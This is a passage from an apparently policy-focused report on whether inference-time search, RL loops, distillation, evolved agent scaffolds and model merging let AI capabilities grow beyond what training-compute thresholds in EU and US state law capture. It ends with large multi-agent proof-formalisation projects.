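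Developers can also design a model for search from the start. Roberts and colleagues analysed 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on eight tasks to find which would do best with a fixed amount of compute for training and a fixed amount for repeated sampling. They found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same inference compute. When they trained such models, the models did better, even after fine-tuning.

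Two models with identical training compute can therefore gain different amounts from search, yet they fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold. The example model, with 150 training tokens per parameter, is closer to the design that suits search. However, Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to training runs of 10^25 FLOP, which is far more compute than is used to train models with under a billion parameters.

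Harder tasks seem to favour larger models. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. If research resembles SciCode, a small model would fall further behind a larger one when both search, although it might still match a larger one that does not search.

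*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model of search, in which a judge picks the best of several answers. In this model, generating more answers helps more than extra training if the judge is accurate and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

SWE-bench Lite and SciCode come closest to the tasks that worry regulators, but neither measures how often a model finds a working exploit or makes a useful discovery as its token budget grows.

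### What training run would a search stand in for?

Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is the best one to convert because it comes from large and fairly recent models. In that estimate, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Suppose the example model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, normally writes 10,000 tokens on a task. At this exchange rate, it could match a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP that writes 10,000 tokens by writing 144,000. That would take about 2.9 × 10^16 FLOP of inference compute, which costs two cents at Heim and Koessler's price.

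The table extends the conversion to larger searches. Its last column uses Ruiloba Portilla's own figure, in which increasing inference compute by 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, replaces a tenfold increase in training compute.

| Inference compute per task | Equivalent training run at 14 to 10 | Equivalent training run at 25 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 10 times normal | 6.6 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
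| 100 times normal | 4.8 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 times normal | 3.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The equivalent run passes 10^25 with little extra inference compute, because the model started 10 per cent below that line. It passes 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, at 16 times the normal inference compute at the first rate and 29 times at the second. But the measurement covers only one tenfold step in training compute, which takes the example model to 9 × 10^25. The last two rows are correct only if the same rate continues beyond that point, which the two sides dispute.

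The bolder claims in the debate rest on the same assumption. Ansari writes that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference, but gives no measurement. At the first rate, 14 times the inference for each tenfold cut in training compute, this would take about 200 times the inference. Ord's example of a 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 one would take about 3,000 times the inference at the first rate and 16,000 times at the second. His figure of 10,000 is therefore reasonable if the rate holds across all three tenfold cuts.

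The conversion has problems even for one step, because Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, not FLOP. If the models with less training compute had about a third as many parameters, each of their tokens would have taken about a third of the compute, and 14 times the tokens would have taken only about 4.5 times the compute. The table would then overstate how much inference compute search needs to make up for less training compute.

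A more serious problem is that the estimate comes from comparing different models, rather than from giving one model more tokens. Each point averages up to ten of the best results within a range of training compute and tokens. A recent model with unusually efficient training can raise its group's average, so some of the apparent gain from search may come from better training. The training compute figures for most closed models are also estimates.

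The rate also varies by task. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models needed about ten times the tokens to make up for a tenfold difference in training compute. On questions that depend on facts a model never learned, extra inference compute may not make up for less training at all. The conversion is a fair guide to a tenfold difference on scientific and mathematical reasoning, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It gives little information about a hundredfold difference, and none about what the larger model could do with the same search.

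### Where the exchange stops, and whether the limit is moving

Search replaces the most training compute on tasks where answers can be checked reliably with little compute and the model has at least a small chance of success on each attempt. Formal proofs and some programming tasks fit this description well. If the 2023 estimate for such tasks is right, using a million times the normal inference compute could make the example model equivalent to one trained with 9 × 10^27 FLOP. Without a reliable check, the selection methods that Brown and colleagues tried stopped improving at around 100 attempts. Epoch AI also describes the trade between inference and training compute as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude.

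When performance plateaus, training compute is what limits it only if the model lacks some knowledge or skill that the task needs. More attempts won't supply what is missing, so somebody has to train the model further or give it tools that fill the gap. If the cause is instead a poor search method or a verifier that accepts too many wrong answers, anyone with access to the model can fix that after release without changing its weights. Regulators can't identify the cause from a flat curve alone.

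The limits on replacing training compute with inference compute have been loosening. On most of the benchmarks Ruiloba Portilla studied, the number of tokens used to get the best score grew between 2024 and 2026, but the gain from a given increase in tokens showed no clear trend. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens didn't get the highest score.

Better training is one reason for this. ARC Prize argues that nobody could have reached o3's score by giving GPT-4 more compute, and GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent on the same kind of puzzle. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that reasoning models' gains on some science and maths tests match those from ten times the training compute. That estimate combines the effects of reinforcement learning, which developers used to make long reasoning productive, and of the extra tokens the models then used. The EU and the states count at least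 part of the reinforcement learning compute towards their thresholds, but none of the compute used to generate the extra tokens.

Search is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one broad index fell by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the data give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Some of that fall comes from more efficient models rather than cheaper computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. So even if the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute never improves, more people will be able to make that substitution where it works.

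### An experiment that could settle the dispute

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) has the right design, on a small scale, for separating the effect of pretraining from the effect of compute used afterwards. It tests two small models built for ARC puzzles and uses test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights separately for each puzzle. Each model starts from scratch or from one of four stages of pretraining, and each version gets the same four test-time budgets. The 40 runs of 400 puzzles took about 204 days of computing on a single chip, three-quarters of it at test time.

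A similar grid for language models could use five models from one family, trained with 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. All five would need the same kind of data, the same training method and a similar share of reinforcement learning, so that researchers don't mistake more efficient training for better search. The researchers would give the smaller models between one and a million attempts at each task and try several search methods. They would measure compute in FLOP, including the verifier's. The tasks should include some with reliable checks and some without, as well as cyberattacks on isolated test systems.

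Training such a family from scratch would cost nearly $80 million at Heim and Koessler's price, but the largest developers already have models they could use instead. The search would cost much less, about $140,000 for a million attempts at each of 100 tasks with a model the size of the example model. The largest model would need only enough attempts to measure its normal score, which is the target for the smaller models.

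If the smaller models' scores kept rising until they reached that target on the cyberattack tasks, Ord would be right that a model far below a threshold can match one far above it on the tasks that matter. If their scores levelled off well short of the target with every search method, even with a perfect verifier, the evidence would favour Ruiloba Portilla's view that training compute limits what search can achieve. It seems more likely that the smaller models would reach the target on some tasks but not others, and regulators would then need to know which group the dangerous tasks belong to.

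## When search results are trained back into the model

Once a search has found a good answer, a developer can train the model on it. The model may then solve similar problems in one attempt instead of a thousand, which also makes it a better starting point for the next search. Because this search happens while the developer is still changing the weights, lawmakers can count its compute toward a training threshold. How much that helps depends on how much compute the repeated search and training takes and how much the model gains from it.

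### How the loop works

Most versions have four steps.

1. The model writes many attempts at each of a set of problems.
2. A verifier scores the attempts, for example by running tests on a program or comparing a final answer with the known one.
3. The developer trains the model on the attempts that passed. In RL, the training program usually also makes the failed attempts less likely.
4. The next round starts from the improved model, often with harder problems.

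The Go program AlphaGo Zero, Ord's example of such a loop, used most of its compute searching for moves. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11. The program therefore used about 540 times as much compute to find a move as to learn from it, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the total.

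AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero could start from random play, because even a random game has a winner. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) explains that RL on language models therefore always starts from a pretrained model.

STaR, which researchers at Stanford and Google published in 2022, was an early loop of this kind for language models. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in a right answer. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to it. The improved model then generated the data for the next round.

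Newer methods join generation and training in a single process, as Plaat and colleagues describe in *Agentic Large Language Models*. One of them is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

- advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

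Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the scores then give the model nothing to learn from. Such failures are common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85 per cent of the time, and a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts will fail all 16 about 99.8 per cent of the time. The failed attempts still use compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute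 Go?* (2026) treats the number of attempts, their length and the number of weight updates as competing uses of one compute budget, and accounts for the compute used to judge the attempts.

### How the keep rate changes the total

Suppose the example model from the first section, which has 10^11 parameters and took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, writes 5 × 10^12 tokens of attempted solutions. Generating them takes 10^24 FLOP, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A verifier accepts 1 per cent of the tokens, and training on those takes another 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If generation counts towards the total, the model reaches about 1.003 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. If it doesn't, the total is 9.03 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

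How much the counting rule matters depends on the keep rate, the share of generated tokens that the developer trains on. In the table, the developer always keeps 5 × 10^10 tokens of accepted solutions, so it has to generate more tokens as the keep rate falls.

| Keep rate | Tokens generated | Compute for generation | Total with generation | Total without generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^11 | 2 × 10^22 | 9.05 × 10^24 | 9.03 × 10^24 |
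| 10% | 5 × 10^11 | 10^23 | 9.13 × 10^24 | 9.03 × 10^24 |
| 1% | 5 × 10^12 | 10^24 | 1.003 × 10^25 | 9.03 × 10^24 |
| 0.1% | 5 × 10^13 | 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 9.03 × 10^24 |

The full count crosses the threshold at a keep rate of about 1 per cent, but the narrow count never crosses it because the amount of accepted data stays the same. If the developer instead always generated 5 × 10^12 tokens and kept more of them, the narrow count would also cross the threshold, but only at a keep rate above one third.

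If the accepted solutions were equally good in every row, the four models would be about equally capable, although their full totals differ by a factor of two. So the full count measures how much search the developer needed, not how much the model improved. The count can even fall as the model gets better, because in a second round on the same problems, the improved model would succeed more often and need fewer attempts to produce the same amount of data.

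Erben and colleagues argued against counting this compute at all because the keep rate varies. A developer might keep the best of 10 answers or the best of 100, so no standard amount of compute per training example would be right. That is a good reason not to use a standard amount, but a developer can log every token its own model generates, which is roughly what the EU's guidelines call for. Erben and colleagues also proposed letting developers leave small items out of detailed tracking if these came to less than 20 per cent of the total. In the 1 per cent row, generation is only 10 per cent of the total, but counting it determines which side of the threshold the model is on.

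They would count the same search if the developer ran it as RL, because the attempts then depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training another model. For RL, though, it matters less whether the law counts generation. Weight updates on all 5 × 10^12 tokens, including the failed attempts, would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The example model's total would then be 1.3 × 10^25 with generation and 1.2 × 10^25 without it, both over the EU's threshold. Without generation, the count misses at most a quarter of RL compute when the developer trains once on every attempt, but far more when the developer discards most attempts.

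### How much training compute goes to RL

When lawmakers chose their thresholds, training after pretraining used very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3 405B on example answers, about 1 per cent of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP it used for pretraining. AllenAI, a research institute, trained the model further to produce Tülu 405B. One stage of that training, on pairs of better and worse answers, used only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

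Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about 20 per cent of its training compute after pretraining. If the example model used the same share, its total would rise from 9 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. Ord estimates that Grok 4 used far more compute after pretraining, about 10^26 FLOP.

These are outside estimates for a few models, and Erben and colleagues note that most developers don't publish a breakdown by stage. Experiments with small models give some idea of whether RL's share is likely to keep growing. Shen and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on examples of reasoning about positions, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. They varied the split of compute between pretraining and RL. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32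 per cent as the total budget grew. When a model had very little pretraining, extra RL didn't make up for it.

A formula fitted to all the runs put the best share at about 20 per cent for 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for 680 million. The experiments used up to about 10^20 FLOP for RL, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold, so they don't show the best share for a leading model. But they suggest that a law that counted only pretraining would miss more as budgets grew.

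They also found that, at a fixed amount of RL compute, a model's pretraining loss predicted its puzzle score with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models trained on more data also improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on maths problems. This supports the defenders' view that search amplifies what pretraining provides, at least when developers use the same RL method. It is also consistent with the large gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal pretraining loss but very different amounts of RL.

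The gains may also be uneven. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in capability scores may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. If so, a large RL compute total would be better evidence of a model's ability in programming and maths than of its ability to plan a laboratory procedure.

### Does RL add abilities or make them more reliable?

Researchers have argued about this since April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL using pass@k, or coverage after k attempts. RL improved pass@1, but when k was large, the original models solved at least as many problems as the RL-trained ones. On this view, RL mostly teaches a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

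The dispute matters for regulation because it affects whether testers can detect dangerous abilities before RL training. If RL only improves reliability, testers could find these abilities in advance by giving the pretrained model thousands of attempts at a task. If RL adds new abilities, that test would miss them.

*OMEGA* (2025) supports the sceptical side. In its maths experiments, RL produced strong gains on individual skills, with accuracy often above 69 per cent. But models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues, however, reported in the same year that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

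*Select and Improve* (2026) gives one possible explanation. In its experiments, RL extended the skill of combining steps but didn't create it. The researchers chained short algebra problems so that each answer fed into the next. RL taught a model that had already seen two-part chains to solve chains of three to five parts, but it didn't help a model that had seen no chains, even though that model could solve each part on its own.

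Work by Cai and colleagues suggests that very little outside help can be enough to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems. Ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the original models. They then tried a procedure with repeated rounds. In each round, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, picked 20 near the limit of its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked reasoning for them, and then ran RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models.

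However, a score at 256 attempts can't fully separate new abilities from rare ones. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it only a 2.5 per cent chance of solving it within 256. If training raises its success rate to 1 in 100, that chance becomes 92 per cent. The original model could also have solved the problem with enough attempts, even though the scores make it look newly solvable.

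In chess, researchers can measure how likely a model is to choose each legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 barely changed for the larger models while pass@1 rose. The models still struggled with lines of play longer than five moves. Both sides are therefore partly right, depending on how hard the problem is for the model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning: A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make* (2026) continues the argument.

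Cai's and Shen's groups experimented only with small models, and their RL runs were tiny compared with Ord's estimate for Grok 4. A much longer run might find things that these couldn't. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled RL expanded what a model could solve.

Even if RL only improved reliability, it could make a model much more dangerous. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A user without a verifier couldn't have picked out the one success in 200, but can use a model that is usually right. Someone with a reliable verifier gains less, because they could already have searched with the older model.

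### Passing the results to a smaller model

Distillation lets one model benefit from a search that used another model's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos collected several measured cases of distillation. In one study, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less training compute. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA, distilled from Meta's Llama 2 7B, used 50 times less. Only the 60 per cent figure compares models at equal performance, so the other two are better evidence of reduced compute than of how much ability the distilled models kept.

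Training on generated data can also greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model that improved from 45 to 68 per cent on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, after fine-tuning on synthetic data with about 2 per cent more compute. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent with similar techniques. They add that small models seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across different subjects. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator worried about one dangerous skill, which a small model might gain without that flexibility.

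Suppose a teacher with 10^12 active parameters writes 5 × 10^12 tokens of attempted solutions to hard problems, which takes 10^25 FLOP. A verifier accepts 1 per cent. A student with 10^10 parameters, pretrained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, then trains on the accepted solutions. The student's own training takes about 9.03 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Who ran the search and how the student's developer got the data make a large difference:

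| Where the data came from | Student's likely total in the EU | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own teacher, kept private | 1.09 × 10^25 | The teacher's training |
| Another company's teacher, bought privately | 1.09 × 10^25, if the developer can find out | The teacher's training |
| A public data set | 9.03 × 10^23 | The teacher's training and the whole search |

The developer in the second row may be unable to work out the total, because the teacher's owner may not disclose the teacher's size. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a training set built with 17 different models, many of them closed. In the third row, the search may not count toward any model's total. If the teacher never trains on its own results, the 10^25 FLOP isn't part of its training compute either.

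Cai and colleagues' experiment shows how little data a student may need from its teacher. The teacher supplied 60 worked solutions, 20 in each of three rounds. If each solution were 10,000 tokens long and the teacher had 10^12 active parameters, writing all 60 would take 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about an eight-millionth of the EU's threshold. The student still did a lot of computation itself, including up to 256 attempts per problem with each of three random seeds, but the teacher's contribution would make no difference to any compute total.

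### What better counting and disclosure could do

American states could remove much of the ambiguity by counting every token a developer generates for training, including those it discards. A developer would then gain nothing by running a search as data generation instead of RL. A similar rule could cover bought data if sellers had to disclose the compute they used to generate it. Public data is harder to cover because it passes through many hands and may have no record of its origin.

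Better counting wouldn't help in a case like the GSM8K one, where 2 per cent more compute would only take the example model from 9 × 10^24 to 9.18 × 10^24 FLOP. It also wouldn't help with a student that learns from a teacher's public solutions, unless the law assigned the student some of the teacher's compute as well. But Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a student's ability came from each teacher.

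A regulator would also find it hard to check a developer's count of generated tokens. An estimate based on chips and running time includes generation on the developer's own hardware, whereas the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens covers only training. A large gap between the two could reveal an undeclared search. But Erben and colleagues found that such estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average even without any search. The search at a 1 per cent keep rate would add only about 11 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent, the ratio would be about 2.1, barely above the factor of two by which honest estimates can differ.

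A more detailed disclosure would be less work for a regulator to use than an investigation. For each model, the developer could separately report the compute used for pretraining, generating attempts, updating weights and running verifiers, along with the number of tokens generated and kept and the names of any teacher models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a much simpler figure in December 2026. He wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP per training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A breakdown would show whether that total included the attempts generated during RL and the compute for synthetic data.

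Compute figures alone wouldn't show what RL adds. Developers would also have to publish test results for the same model before and after RL, with one attempt per task and with several thousand, on tasks such as finding software flaws. If the model could already solve nearly all the same tasks before RL, given enough attempts, regulators could test it at that stage and use the results as an early warning. If RL made many new tasks solvable, regulators would have to test again after every large round of training, even one that added only a few per cent to the model's total compute.

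## Populations of programs, agents and models

A developer can also keep the results of a search outside the model. Population-based search stores candidates in an archive, where improvements accumulate even if nobody changes the model's weights. The candidates can be solutions to one problem, scaffolds around a fixed model, or models themselves. A better scaffold or model may help with many tasks rather than just one.

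### Evolving a program for one problem

Researchers had already used language models to mutate programs, mostly for puzzles and artificial problems, when Google DeepMind built FunSearch to work on open problems in mathematics. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest set of points, with no three in a line, in a grid with three positions in each dimension (lines can wrap around the edges).

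The researchers wrote most of the program, including a routine that adds points one at a time and an evaluator that measures the finished set. FunSearch evolved only the function that determines which point to try next. In each round, it took two earlier versions of the function from its archive, favouring high scores, and gave them to a language model in order of score. The model wrote a new version, which the evaluator discarded if it failed to run within the limits or produced an invalid set. Otherwise, the evaluator scored it and added it to the archive.

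A search that always builds on its best candidate can get stuck making small variations on one early success. FunSearch therefore divided its population of programs into "islands" that evolved separately. From time to time, it cleared the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. It also raised the lower bound on the rate at which the largest sets grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the evolved code and used it to raise the bound further. The model stayed fixed and wrote about a million programs, so the first section's example of a million candidates, which used about 1/9,000 of the example model's training compute, is realistic. Scoring the programs took more machines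 than writing them. A run typically used 150 evaluators on ordinary processors and 15 copies of the program that called the model.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, applies the same method to a wider range of code. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct, high-scoring programs return to the archive. AlphaEvolve can keep the archive varied with islands or MAP-Elites, which groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group.

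According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, code for multiplying matrices, circuit designs and compiler output. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that it has also found new mathematical constructions. Each run solves only the problem somebody specified, and specifying it can take a lot of work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints led to valid solutions.

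Some individual results have wide effects. For example, faster code for multiplying matrices lets a company train larger models on the same chips in the same time. But if the company does so, its training compute rises, so a compute threshold can still cover that gain.

### Evolving the scaffold around a model

Improved scaffolds are harder to detect with a training-compute threshold, because they can help a model with many tasks without adding to its training compute. The best-documented example takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

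They started with one coding agent, which ran on a fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite whole files. In each round, OpenAI's o1 model read the record of a failed task and proposed an improvement. The agent then made the change to its own code, and the researchers tested the new version on programming tasks. They kept it in the archive if it could still edit code, which was true of about half the new agents. The search program chose the next parent with a probability proportional to this weight:

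- weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first part favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few chances to produce others. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves a fifth and has no children gets almost the same weight, 0.047. This lets the search return to a weak agent whose design might lead somewhere better. The final agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

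After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, agents using o3-mini raised the score on 50 tasks from 14 to 38 per cent. The best agent from that run scored 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original. Choosing the best of many agents on just 50 tasks had probably favoured some that were lucky.

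Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always build on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping an archive made the largest difference, and letting agents improve the code they use to change themselves also helped. But a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000, while each of the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000, so some of the full method's lead may come from spending more.

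Some of the gain also came from using more compute per task. The evolved agents had better tools for viewing and editing parts of files, but their scaffold also used repeated sampling, making several attempts at a task and asking a model to choose the best. A fair test of the scaffold would give the original agent the same number of tokens to spend on independent attempts.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its own rules for managing the archive or choosing parents, and later systems were designed to improve its search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent and its descendants together, called a clade, so it can favour an agent with a mediocre score but promising descendants. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can modify its own procedure for making changes, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*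 (2026) attributes gains across different domains to this approach.

The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while it works on a task. Before release, an evaluator can't test the scaffold a customer will end up with, because the agent hasn't built it yet.

### How well evolved scaffolds transfer

Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with other models, and tested each agent on the benchmark it hadn't evolved on. The table shows the share of tasks solved with the original scaffold and with the evolved one.

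| Where the scaffold evolved | Where they tested it | Original | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
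| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to Polyglot, where it raised the score by 14.7 points, nearly as much as the 16.5 from a scaffold evolved on Polyglot itself. It also produced a larger gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older model used in the search.

The scaffold from Polyglot did much worse. With either Claude model it gained about one point, which could easily be chance. The search had probably fixed mostly problems specific to o3-mini. The Claude models may not have had those problems, since both already did far better than o3-mini with the original scaffold. The researchers, however, read these results too as evidence of general improvement.

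All these tests were of programming. A scaffold that evolved only on Python tasks also worked well in other languages, but this does not show that it would help plan a laboratory experiment. Hyperagents' gains across domains are a reason to expect wider transfer from newer systems.

The original agent was deliberately simple. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent did about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked. An evaluator using that human-designed agent would have seen roughly the same ability without any evolution. But on Polyglot, the evolved agent far surpassed Aider, a well-known agent that people had developed for more than a year, so testing with a good existing scaffold can miss abilities that a search could find.

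Transfer also makes compute harder to count. If one company spends $22,000 evolving a scaffold and publishes the code, anyone can run it with a different model. A regulator would then have to decide whether to add the search compute to the total for the model used in the search, for every model the scaffold improves, or for none.

### Evolving the weights

Populations of models raise this problem less often, because the gain ends up in one set of weights. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) uses evolutionary search to combine existing models, aiming for a merged model that outperforms all of them. One method mixes the models' weights layer by layer, and the search varies how much each model contributes. Another sends each token through layers taken from different models, and the search varies the order of those layers. The two methods can also be combined.

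Most of the compute goes into testing, since averaging weights takes almost none. If a developer tests 1,000 merges of models the size of the example model, and each merge writes 1,000 tokens in answer to each of 500 questions, the testing takes 10^20 FLOP, about 0.001 per cent of the example model's training compute. *Model Merging* (2026) nevertheless describes repeated evaluation as a substantial burden of the evolutionary approach and presents a way to reduce it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next recipe, gives competitive results with far fewer tests, especially when only the mixing proportions vary.

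The gain from merging is general in the sense that a merged model uses its new weights for every task. But merging recombines what the original models have learned, and the search selects only for what its tests measure, so a recipe chosen for its score on mathematics questions could make the model worse at something else. Merging is also the only kind of population search in which the training total can rise sharply, because the EU adds together the compute used to train the original models.

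### Teams of agents in mathematics

The largest searches reported in late 2026 used teams of agents that shared their results. These teams are populations in a looser sense, since the agents divide up the work instead of competing to become parents. They still have an archive of statements with computer-checked proofs, and each agent can build on what the others have proved.

In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematical argument was already known, and the task was to write out every step in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and generated about 6 billion output tokens. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave them only occasional instructions about what to do next.

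The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and other agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on. The platform isn't specific to Fermat. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used it with three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, a result about sums of three primes, in three days.

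A second Fermat run in November did not use Prove2Me. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 agents a shared database and ordinary programming tools, with one agent leading the rest. The agents finished in 28.7 hours using a third of the first run's output tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so these reductions don't measure how much the newer model or the new arrangement helped.

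A third of 6 billion tokens is 2 billion, or about 2 million per agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the 2 billion tokens would cost $80,000, and the first run's 6 billion would cost $240,000.

In October, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record and produced a new result in group theory.

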